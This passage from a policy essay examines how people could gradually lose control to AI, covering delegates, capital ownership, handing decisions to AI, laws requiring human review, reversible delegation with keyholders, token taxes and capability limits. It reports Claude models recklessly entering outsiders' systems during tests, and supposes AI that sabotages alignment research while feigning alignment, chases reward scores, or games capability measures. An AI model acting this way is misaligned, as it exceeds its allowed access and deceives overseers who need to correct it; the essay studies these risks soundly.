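Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want to buy. He gives the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he thinks influence Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who write them. Davidson answers that people would own the AI that produces culture. Duvenaud doubts that this would help much, because the owners might be shareholders in companies that compete to make the best clickbait.

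A reader of this exchange offered a more hopeful argument. People have limited attention, and it may not take many resources to make content about as engaging as possible. If 1% of the AI producing content argued for human control and 99% argued against it, both sides might be equally engaging, and people could choose the one they found more convincing.

Aligned AI can't fully solve this problem, because it does what people want even if something else has changed what they want. If the driver comes to believe voting is a waste of time and tells his AI to stop helping him vote, a faithful AI will probably stop.

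### Bargains that give away control later

People could also lose control through deals that benefit them in the short term. Krueger imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI do as it pleases afterward. Each leader who takes such a deal puts pressure on the others to do the same, because they need power now to have any later.

Davidson objects that this deal assumes misaligned AI, since otherwise the leader could hand control to AI that represented his interests. Krueger disagrees, because he thinks leaders may have to choose between keeping control and winning, and that many will choose to win.

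Krueger illustrates this with two competing teams of people and AI. Only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction, but requires that its people stay in charge. Krueger expects Team A to win, although its people will no longer be in charge.

Greenblatt thinks B need not be at a disadvantage if its AI is aligned. The AI can compete exactly as A's does, as long as it eventually lets people decide how to use the resources. Keeping people alive would cost little, since he estimates that food for everyone now costs around 1% of world output.

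If alignment is still unsolved, B does pay a price. In Greenblatt's version of the contest, B starts with a random lead of between minus three and plus three months, so it wins half the time. Now suppose B spends one month on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. It still finishes first only if its lead was more than one month, which happens a third of the time. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is therefore

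1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

A government in B's position would have good reason to slow the race first. Greenblatt thinks this delay would happen only once, and that a defeat for B would be a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment. Krueger expects repeated delays, because people would have to gather strong evidence that each new system was safe, while rivals who skipped this step would gain on them.

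### AI delegates

An *AI delegate* represents one person's interests in politics, law or markets. The driver's delegate could appeal against a wrong decision on his housing support, read draft laws for him and tell him how his representative voted. Greenblatt recommends delegates as one of the best protections against disempowerment. He expects people to keep control of companies and governments, and delegates would help them foresee a decision's consequences in time to vote against it.

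Kulveit and his co-authors also recommended AI delegates, but Kulveit doubts that they would be enough. States and companies would have AI too, and could buy much more computing power for it. A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers have human brains, so she can sometimes outsmart them. A cheap AI may have no such chance against one that costs a thousand times as much to run.

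Companies also have more to gain from AI than individuals do. Large organisations are now slow to work things out because the thinking is split among many people, who misunderstand one another and lose information. AI could remove that problem. Kulveit expects a company's AI systems to work together smoothly, while AI delegates acting for individuals would have to reconcile millions of different goals.

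But delegates could also help individuals cooperate. Suppose a delivery platform lobbies for a rule that would earn it €80 million a year and cost each of a million drivers €100. Few drivers would spend a day studying the draft to save €100, so the rule might pass even though it costs the drivers €100 million in total. Their delegates could read it in seconds. Each delegate could pledge €5 on its driver's behalf to a campaign against the rule, on condition that at least 800,000 drivers did the same, which would raise at least €4 million. Drivers could hardly arrange this without delegates.

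The platform could still outspend the drivers, since the rule is worth up to €80 million a year to it. It could also offer 300,000 of them a better deal, and the agreement would collapse with only 700,000 left. So delegates would make the drivers much stronger than they are today, but still weaker than the platform.

How much a weaker delegate loses probably depends on the task. If the rules clearly entitle the driver to housing support, a delegate that can find the right rule may do as well as the most expensive one. A negotiation has no right answer to find, so extra ability is likely to matter much more. Kulveit's research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of unequal power, but had to cut the experiments to almost nothing for lack of money.

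Delegates would also be unequal if rich people could buy better ones. One proposal is for the government to give every citizen an equally powerful delegate and have all the delegates debate in a kind of parliament. That would deal with the inequality, but citizens would then depend on the government for their delegates even when they were suing it.

Kulveit concludes that people also need a state that aims to empower them. He may be right, but delegates were supposed to help citizens keep the state working in their interest. They seem more useful for keeping a government accountable to its citizens than for restoring that accountability once it is lost.

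### Capital ownership as protection

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owning the capital would not be enough to keep people in charge either. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within a century or two they had minor influence at best, even in many countries that avoided violence.

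Millidge gives several reasons for this. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and most of it went to newcomers. Aristocrats couldn't buy a share of every new business, just as most savers today can't invest in every start-up. A landowner also couldn't charge a factory owner the full value of a site, because the factory owner knew much better what he could earn there. And shareholders usually have little control over the managers who run their company.

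Even if the original owners lost only 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they would have lost half of it after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If they kept half of their share in each round, they would have about 3% of it left after five.

Some readers pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, while others replied that this counts only the families that survived as nobles. A more important objection is that the newcomers who displaced the aristocrats were working for themselves. One reader argued that aligned AI would be like giving aristocrats who held a given share of the capital the same share of industrialists and workers, all fully devoted to enriching them.

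Millidge's argument therefore depends on whether some wealth escapes human direction and then grows faster than the rest. Suppose people direct 90% of all wealth, which grows 8% a year, while the other 10% grows 10% a year. People start with nine times as much as there is outside their direction. Their share falls to half after *t* years, when

9 × (1.08 / 1.10)^*t* = 1

Solving this gives *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.10 / 1.08), or about 120 years. The time depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates.

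| Yearly growth of the other wealth | Share that people direct after 50 years | Years until their share falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 88% | 476 |
| 10% | 78% | 120 |
| 13% | 48% | 49 |

In this example, people's wealth would grow about 10,000-fold over 120 years at 8% a year. But they would no longer direct most of the economy, and they might be unable to stop the rest of it from using land or energy they needed.

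Such a gap can exist only if there is some wealth that people don't direct. This could happen if the law let AI own property, if AI managed people's money for purposes they didn't choose, or if AI served institutions that no person really controls. Davidson sees no competitive reason to let AI own anything, because a person can compete just as well by letting AI make money for him without asking permission at each step.

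The other wealth must also grow faster than people's wealth year after year. If everyone has equally good AI, returns should be similar, but people spend some of theirs. If both sides earn 10% and people spend 2% of their wealth each year, their wealth grows by only 8%. AI that people can trust might also cost more to run.

A single loss would matter much less. If people lost a tenth of their wealth once and then grew as fast as everyone else, their share would fall from 90% to 89% and stay there. Whether owning capital protects people therefore depends largely on whether the costs are one-time or recurring, which Greenblatt and Krueger disagree about.

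The last condition is that governments fail to correct the gap. In the first year, an 18% tax on income from the other wealth would keep people's share at 90% if the government gave them the money. The 50% tax that Davidson suggests would increase their share.

Kulveit replies that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people who live on capital need the state to stay on their side. Davidson points out that property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud answers that people who can work have something to fall back on. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

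Owning capital also doesn't help people who have none, like the driver. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the yearly return. If the driver received €100,000 and earned 8%, he would have €8,000 a year. But if he spent the whole return each year while other wealth grew 8% a year, his share of total wealth would fall by about 90% in thirty years. The scheme could give him a secure income, but it would not preserve his economic influence unless he reinvested nearly all of the return.

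In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small income from capital forever. He expects life to be comfortable at first, perhaps for a long time. He fears that land or power will eventually become scarce, and that others will come to see a family's acre as "criminally decadent" because it could support millions of digital beings instead.

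### The case for handing over decisions

Davidson expects aligned AI to govern better than people do, and he compares keeping people in charge of important decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. He argues that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The driver might get the right payment every time, and the government might do what voters had asked for.

In that case people would give up the work of deciding but keep effective control, like the citizens' assembly that set the payments and left the claims to AI. If voters can't set the aims and reverse decisions, they have to trust that the AI is aligned and will stay aligned.

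How sure they should be depends on whether they can reverse the decision. Suppose handing over brings a benefit of 10 if the AI is aligned and a loss of 100 if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that it is aligned, handing over is worthwhile on average only if

10*p* > 100(1 − *p*)

so *p* must be above about 91%. If people could notice the problem and take control back after losing only 5, *p* would need to be above just 33%. It therefore makes sense to hand over housing claims long before the army, and to keep enough caseworkers to take the claims back.

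Davidson himself wants strong evidence of deep alignment before a handover. Krueger expects such evidence to be extremely expensive, even for a perfectly aligned system, and he fears that governments and companies that don't wait for it will win. A government that feared a rival could then hand over at a probability far below 91%, even if it had done this calculation correctly.

### The evidence on current AI

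Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The company thinks they probably lack strong covert abilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model. But it raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes.

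In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

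This is weak evidence that governments will have aligned AI. An AI that could run a government would need to be far more capable than one that is safe because its abilities are limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

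Real failures have been less dramatic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered outsiders' computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. An AI agent working for a government could do a lot of damage in the same way, without seeking power or disobeying anyone.

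These incidents also show how hard AI is to supervise at scale. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts that it thought might involve internet access, and found three of the four cases. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. A government making millions of automated decisions a day would probably also need AI to check its AI, and the two might share blind spots.

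Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, took a more favourable view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought most models of the time were "pretty well aligned", and he would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical person would. He was still very worried about future models.

All this evidence concerns whether AI will do serious harm that its developer did not intend. It doesn't settle whom government AI would serve. A system could pass all these tests and still carry out a minister's secret order to refuse every tenth claim.

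### Whether partial alignment would last

Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI mostly does what people want but keeps falling short in ways that matter. Davidson doubts that this would last. During the years it would take for people to lose influence, governments and companies could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each running at more than a hundred times the speed of human thought.

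Davidson expects alignment either to improve until it is nearly complete or to fail badly. If the AI systems doing alignment research are aligned enough to make progress, they will help build better-aligned successors, which will make further progress. If they are too misaligned to help, they may sabotage the research and pretend to be aligned. The danger is then the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

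Suppose, as a simple model, that AI departs from its principal's intentions in 10% of decisions and that each generation helps to train the next. If each generation departs 20% less often than the one before, the rate falls to about 1% after ten generations, but if each departs 20% more often, it rises to about 62%.

But new work may also create new faults. If each generation removes 20% of existing faults while harder tasks add one percentage point to the fault rate, the rate settles at 5%, where the faults removed equal those added. Partial alignment could therefore last indefinitely. Davidson, arguing against his own view, similarly says that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex.

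He also describes AI that is satisfied as long as it gets its reward, and neither sabotages alignment research nor cares about helping with it. He thinks people would probably notice, though their attempts to fix it might produce AI that seeks power. Others expect AI to become very good at profitable work while staying poor at research that would reveal slow, long-term misalignment. AI companies can easily check whether a program runs, but they might wait decades to learn whether advice on reforming a government was good.

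Governments might not use a solution to alignment even if researchers find one. Davidson imagines companies that stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and states that want AI to justify what they are already doing. He found this more convincing than he expected, but still doubts it is a large risk. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thinks that truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use.

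Because gradual disempowerment is slow, Davidson would postpone much of the work on it until people understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is reasonable if people can still change course by then. But if a few people have already taken control by the time researchers solve alignment, the AI those people install will serve them more reliably than any army or civil service has served a ruler.

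## Rules meant to keep authority with people

Governments could write rules to stop a few people from taking control through AI, or to stop officials from gradually giving it up. Such rules matter most when someone powerful wants to break them. In the past, people often defended their rights by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight. If a government no longer needs their labor, taxes or military service, its rules have to give people another way to penalize anyone who breaks them.

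### What makes a rule hold

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, asks why officials ever respect citizens' rights. He argues that citizens have to police those rights together, which is hard because a ruler rarely attacks everyone at once. He can take land from one group and share some of it with another, and he succeeds if the second group doesn't resist. The two groups could stop him together, but each will act only if it expects the other to, and they may not agree that he has broken a rule. A constitution helps by defining in advance what counts as a breach.

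Weingast applies this to England's revolution of 1688. Earlier that decade, the Tories had accepted it when the Crown drove their Whig rivals out of town governments. When James II turned on the Tories too, both parties abandoned him, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things no king was allowed to do.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea to law in general. In its model, law doesn't need a central authority to punish offenders. Ordinary people can punish them by withdrawing cooperation or ruining their reputations, as long as some institution makes clear to everyone what deserves punishment. This kind of enforcement would work less well in an automated state, where officials would lose little if citizens withdrew their cooperation.

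*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* draws on Weingast and others for the conditions that make a constitution self-enforcing, including clear public limits on the ruler and a bargain that benefits both sides. The charter of 1215 set clear limits and backed them with an armed threat. If King John broke it and did not make amends within forty days, twenty-five barons could seize his castles. The pope annulled it within three months, and civil war followed. The version that lasted, Henry III's of 1225, left out the barons' right to seize castles, but Henry issued it in exchange for a tax. He had some reason to keep his word as long as he might need another tax.

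A simple inequality shows what automation would change. Let *G* be what a ruler gains by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that citizens act together against him, and *L* what he loses if they do. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a ruler would gain 10 by breaking a rule, and citizens have an even chance of acting together against him. If he would lose 60 from a general strike, his expected loss is 30, so he obeys the rule. Once AI does the citizens' work, he might lose only 15 from their protest. His expected loss falls to 7.5, so he breaks the rule, although it is as clear as before. A clearer rule that raised the chance of joint action to 0.8 would raise his expected loss to 12, which would deter him again. But if he could lose only 8, no wording would deter him, because he would come out ahead even if every citizen resisted.

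To keep authority with people, a rule has to be clear and also leave them with something the government wants and they can withhold.

### Laws that require human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company or agency can fully automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.

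The last exception allows a government to authorise its own automation. Dutch law authorises automation for many official decisions that don't involve profiling. German law lets an agency fully automate a decision if a statute permits it and an official would have no discretion.

Adding a person who approves everything doesn't necessarily get around Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a delivery driver whose caseworker almost always accepts the amount the software recommends could argue that the software decided his claim.

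In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier to justify. Member states dropped that change in a later draft, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The wider package was still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) by the law firm White & Case.

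Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. Developers must build each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the office using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

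Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A caseworker who watches several thousand claims on a dashboard might well satisfy the rule, so it is compatible with replacing human decision-makers with AI.

These duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to its preamble, the technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory bodies in time, and complying had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The dates in the table come from White & Case and from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

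| Rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses such as benefits, policing and courts | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in products such as medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, for AI in certain large EU databases that enters service before August 2027 | Compliance due by 31 December 2030 |
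| AI Act, most transparency duties | In force since 2 August 2026 |

When the duties do start, they may not achieve much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green found two flaws in them. First, people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect, which fits much of the evidence on real reviewers. Second, because policymakers assume people can, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The agency and its supplier can then blame the official when something goes wrong.

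A Wisconsin case shows how human discretion can make an algorithm acceptable to a court. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The program's maker kept its method secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could examine how it had produced the score. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges could consider such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence.

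In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American policy too, from the White House's national AI framework to state bills. He doubts that such review keeps anyone accountable.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human checks it proposes work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

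Requiring human review is meant to restore officials who can refuse. If the law required a caseworker to sign every housing decision, a minister who secretly wanted to reject every tenth claim would again need hundreds of accomplices. But a large agency would need thousands of reviewers to check every decision properly.

The requirement is weakest against the government itself. Both the GDPR and the AI Act let each country decide how far regulators may fine its public bodies, so a ministry that ignores them might pay nothing. The driver could sue, but a judgment helps him only if the ministry obeys it. A minister with a majority could also repeal the requirement. In terms of the inequality, the law raises *p* by making a breach easier to recognise, but it does much less to raise *L*. Green's approach works somewhat better because an agency can't use the system without approval. But updates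 can change an approved system, so the agency would have to seek approval repeatedly.

### Delegation that can be reversed

After the revolution of 1688, Parliament passed the Mutiny Act, which let officers punish soldiers for disobedience but expired after a year or less unless Parliament renewed it. A king who stopped calling Parliament would soon have had no lawful way to discipline his army. Parliament still has to renew the law on military discipline regularly.

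A legislature could likewise let AI decide housing claims for two years and require a new vote after that. This counters lock-in because the system would end unless legislators voted to keep it. The votes would take up legislators' time, and agencies would find it harder to plan.

Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes a habit. In November 1979 President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. Under American law such an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and every president since has extended this one. Legislators who depend on an AI system to pay benefits might renew it just as automatically.

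The Mutiny Act also worked because soldiers might have gone home once it lapsed. Software will keep running after its legal authority ends unless engineers design it to stop. For example, nine people chosen by different institutions could each hold a digital key, and the system would stop at the end of each month unless enough of them renewed it. The table assumes that each keyholder independently has a 50% chance of refusing to renew after a serious breach, and a 5% chance of missing an ordinary renewal through illness or error.

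| Keys needed to renew | Chance that the system stops after a breach | Chance of an accidental stop each month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 50% | 0.003% |
| 7 of 9 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 9 of 9 | 99.8% | 37% |

Requiring seven of the nine keys looks like a reasonable compromise for housing support, with an accidental stop about once in ten years. But any three keyholders could then block the country's payments until their demands were met, and for air defence even one accidental stop in ten years would be too many. The figures are also too optimistic if one ruler appoints all nine keyholders, or if whoever runs the data centre can remove the lock or start a copy of the system elsewhere.

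Keyholders will refuse only if the country can manage without the system for a while. Suppose they discover that the software has been underpaying claimants by €50 million a year, and that stopping it would cost claimants €5 million a week in late payments. If reserve staff can restore basic payments within two weeks, stopping the software costs €10 million and is clearly worthwhile. If rebuilding the office takes a hundred weeks, stopping it costs €500 million, or ten years of underpayments. The keyholders will probably tolerate the underpayments in that case, and the minister will know that.

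A reserve therefore gives people leverage even if nobody uses it. If the benefits office had kept 50 of its 500 caseworkers instead of 10, rebuilding it would take just over two years instead of more than three. But those 50 would cost a tenth of the old payroll and need regular practice. A finance minister would be tempted to cut them, because in a normal year the software could do all their work.

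Drills would show whether the reserve works. Ireland's public health service faced an unplanned test in May 2021, when criminals encrypted its computers. Hospitals cancelled many appointments and went back to pen and paper, and the service took about four months to restore its systems. It kept treating patients because doctors and nurses still knew how to work without the computers. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006. It resumed in 2015, while it still had people who could teach it, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

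Bullock and colleagues recommend hybrid institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. People could keep some powers entirely, and budgets, senior appointments and the decision to shut a system down are a natural starting point. These decisions are few enough for people to consider properly, and they affect everything else. Voting on the housing budget once a year, for example, takes far fewer people than reviewing every housing claim.

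But the power over budgets also depends on human workers more than it seems to. In December 2018, President Trump and Congress failed to agree on funding, and much of the US government closed for 35 days. On the last day, so few air traffic controllers came to work that flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a while, and within hours Trump agreed to reopen the government. He was under other pressure too, but unpaid workers staying home had made the dispute very hard to continue. AI agents would keep working as long as they had electricity and computing power. If the government owned the data centres or had paid for ten years in advance, a vote to withhold money wouldn't stop them. To keep this power, parliament would need to approve computing budgets every year and be sure that suppliers would cut the government off if parliament refused.

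Reserved powers also require AI that does not work around them. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Under these rules, the benefits AI, if told to clear the queue by Friday, would leave large payments in the queue if the caseworker who had to approve them was ill.

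A drawback of such a ranking is that the driver might then get his money late. The ranking protects against AI that pursues its task recklessly, but much less against a minister, because a system that always accepts human control is only as safe as the people who control it. A law-following AI might at least refuse some of his orders. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide its development work from 2027. Because this is the company's own policy, Microsoft can also change it whenever it likes.

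### Taxes and public ownership

Other proposals concern government revenue. If AI replaces workers, a state that relies on income tax will run short. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models. The companies would owe the government a percentage of what they charge customers.

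An AI company would pay the tax in the country where the customer uses the model, wherever the computers are. Greece or Argentina could collect it without having an AI company of its own, and a company could not avoid it by moving a data centre to a tax haven. Irwin and colleagues would exempt firms below a revenue threshold, and the tax's introduction could wait until AI profits became very large.

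The proposed tax would apply only to final consumption, so that it doesn't discourage investment. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. If the driver's employer replaced him with AI, it would also be using AI as a business, so it would probably owe nothing. The tax would therefore raise money from consumers but do little to slow the replacement of workers.

To replace €100 billion of lost income tax, a 10% tax on AI sales would also need €1,000 billion a year in taxable sales. Companies would pass some of the tax on to customers, and some people would stop using AI that they would have bought at the untaxed price.

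Companies would have an incentive to underreport their tokens, particularly the hidden ones that a model generates while working out an answer. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which run the models, check the numbers from outside. If that fails, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, as Norway does in its oil industry. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that only auditor access would work today. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own computers could escape the tax completely, unless governments kept track of the chips.

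Powerful countries might object too. The United States threatened tariffs when European countries taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together, which would be harder to block.

The tax would address the loss of public revenue, but it may do nothing about citizens' loss of influence. Irwin and colleagues warn that states living on taxes from AI could neglect their people as oil states do. They overstate the comparison when they write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but the concern is reasonable. They want governments to pass the tax early, while governments still have a reason to care about their people. But because AI companies would pay the tax, citizens could not withhold it. They could boycott AI, but by then they might need it to buy food or see a doctor.

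A state fund that held shares in AI companies would collect part of their profits directly and could pay everyone a dividend. It would also leave the rich with less to gain from a coup.

Alaska gives some idea of how secure such a dividend would be. The state has saved part of its oil income in a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it to help close a budget gap, which left each resident with $1,022. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needed a budget vote like any other spending. Walker's successor won the 2018 election after promising full dividends, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required. The dividend gave Alaskans a reason to resist the cut but no means of doing so, and they could punish a governor because they had the vote.

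Public ownership could even make a government less accountable, as oil wealth may have done after governments nationalized the industry. If that pattern holds for AI, a state fund would be safest in an established democracy like Norway and most dangerous under a ruler who is already unaccountable.

The economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed in 2003 that Nigeria hand its oil revenue directly to its people. The government would then have to tax some of it back. Citizens who have held the money might watch more closely how the government spends it.

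An experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo supports this. Jonathan Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a city that sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, where few people had ever paid a formal tax. Only 11.6% of owners in those neighbourhoods paid the property tax, compared with 0.1% elsewhere, but political participation rose by about five percentage points, or almost a third, as more people went to town meetings or handed in assessments of the government.

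But those residents could refuse to pay, and most did. An automated state could deduct the driver's tax before paying his dividend. He might be angrier about waste than he is now, but his anger would not reduce the government's revenue.

A fund would pass Weingast's test more easily if the government needed citizens' approval to spend its income. Each citizen could hold a share that nobody can sell or confiscate, and the treasury would receive money only after a majority of shareholders approved the budget each year. The government would then need something from its citizens again. But voters might refuse to pay for prisons or foreign aid, or cut off all of the state's funding in a bad year. The arrangement would also need an independent body to keep the register of shares, and a government that could not seize the fund by force.

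### Limits agreed between rivals

None of these domestic rules would last long if a country that kept them lost to a rival that did not. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

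Such limits need a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives each possible next word a probability. If it gave the words that actually followed the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of those probabilities is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, and an agreement could forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity without new safeguards.

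Perplexity is easy to measure, and it has fallen fairly steadily as companies have trained larger models. But on 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He also published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

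Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, can make the model much better at writing software or running an office without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit on text prediction could therefore keep making its models more capable and still comply. Many researchers already worry that this kind of training teaches models to chase high scores instead of doing what people want, so the limit could encourage the more dangerous method. A company could also deliberately make a model slightly worse at predicting text without making it less useful.

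Perplexity is also hard to compare with human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even quite small language models, though those models could not have run a benefits office. A limit would therefore need other evidence of what people and AI can each do. Broad tests of practical work would be more relevant, but they cost more to run, and companies can train models to do well on them too.

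A measure that companies can game also makes restraint harder to sustain. In the game between two states that could each drop human review, a state kept its review only if it gave the next round a weight *w* of at least 0.5. If a cheat can hide for *n* rounds, the condition becomes

*w*ⁿ ≥ 0.5

If cheating can go undetected for five rounds, *w* must be at least 0.87. If AI companies face similar payoffs, the quality of inspection matters as much as the limit itself.

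The agreement would delay the benefits of more capable AI, which could include new medicines. It could also conflict with competition law, which often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The companies that signed would have to trust those that didn't, because an outside developer could catch up, and a government could secretly build a stronger system for its army.

An agreement to limit AI capabilities is meant to counter competition that pushes everyone to hand control to AI before it is safe. It would give people more time to test whether AI is aligned, and might prevent one company from gaining an overwhelming lead. But it would not keep caseworkers in their jobs, because AI can replace them if it does the work about as well for less money. A government could therefore run without people even if AI were limited to slightly above human level.

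States could instead agree directly on decisions that must stay with people. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, but neither can easily check whether the other is complying. Inspectors can count missiles in satellite photographs, but to learn whether an officer really decides or only confirms a computer's recommendation, they would have to sit in the command post and watch what happens when the officer rejects one.
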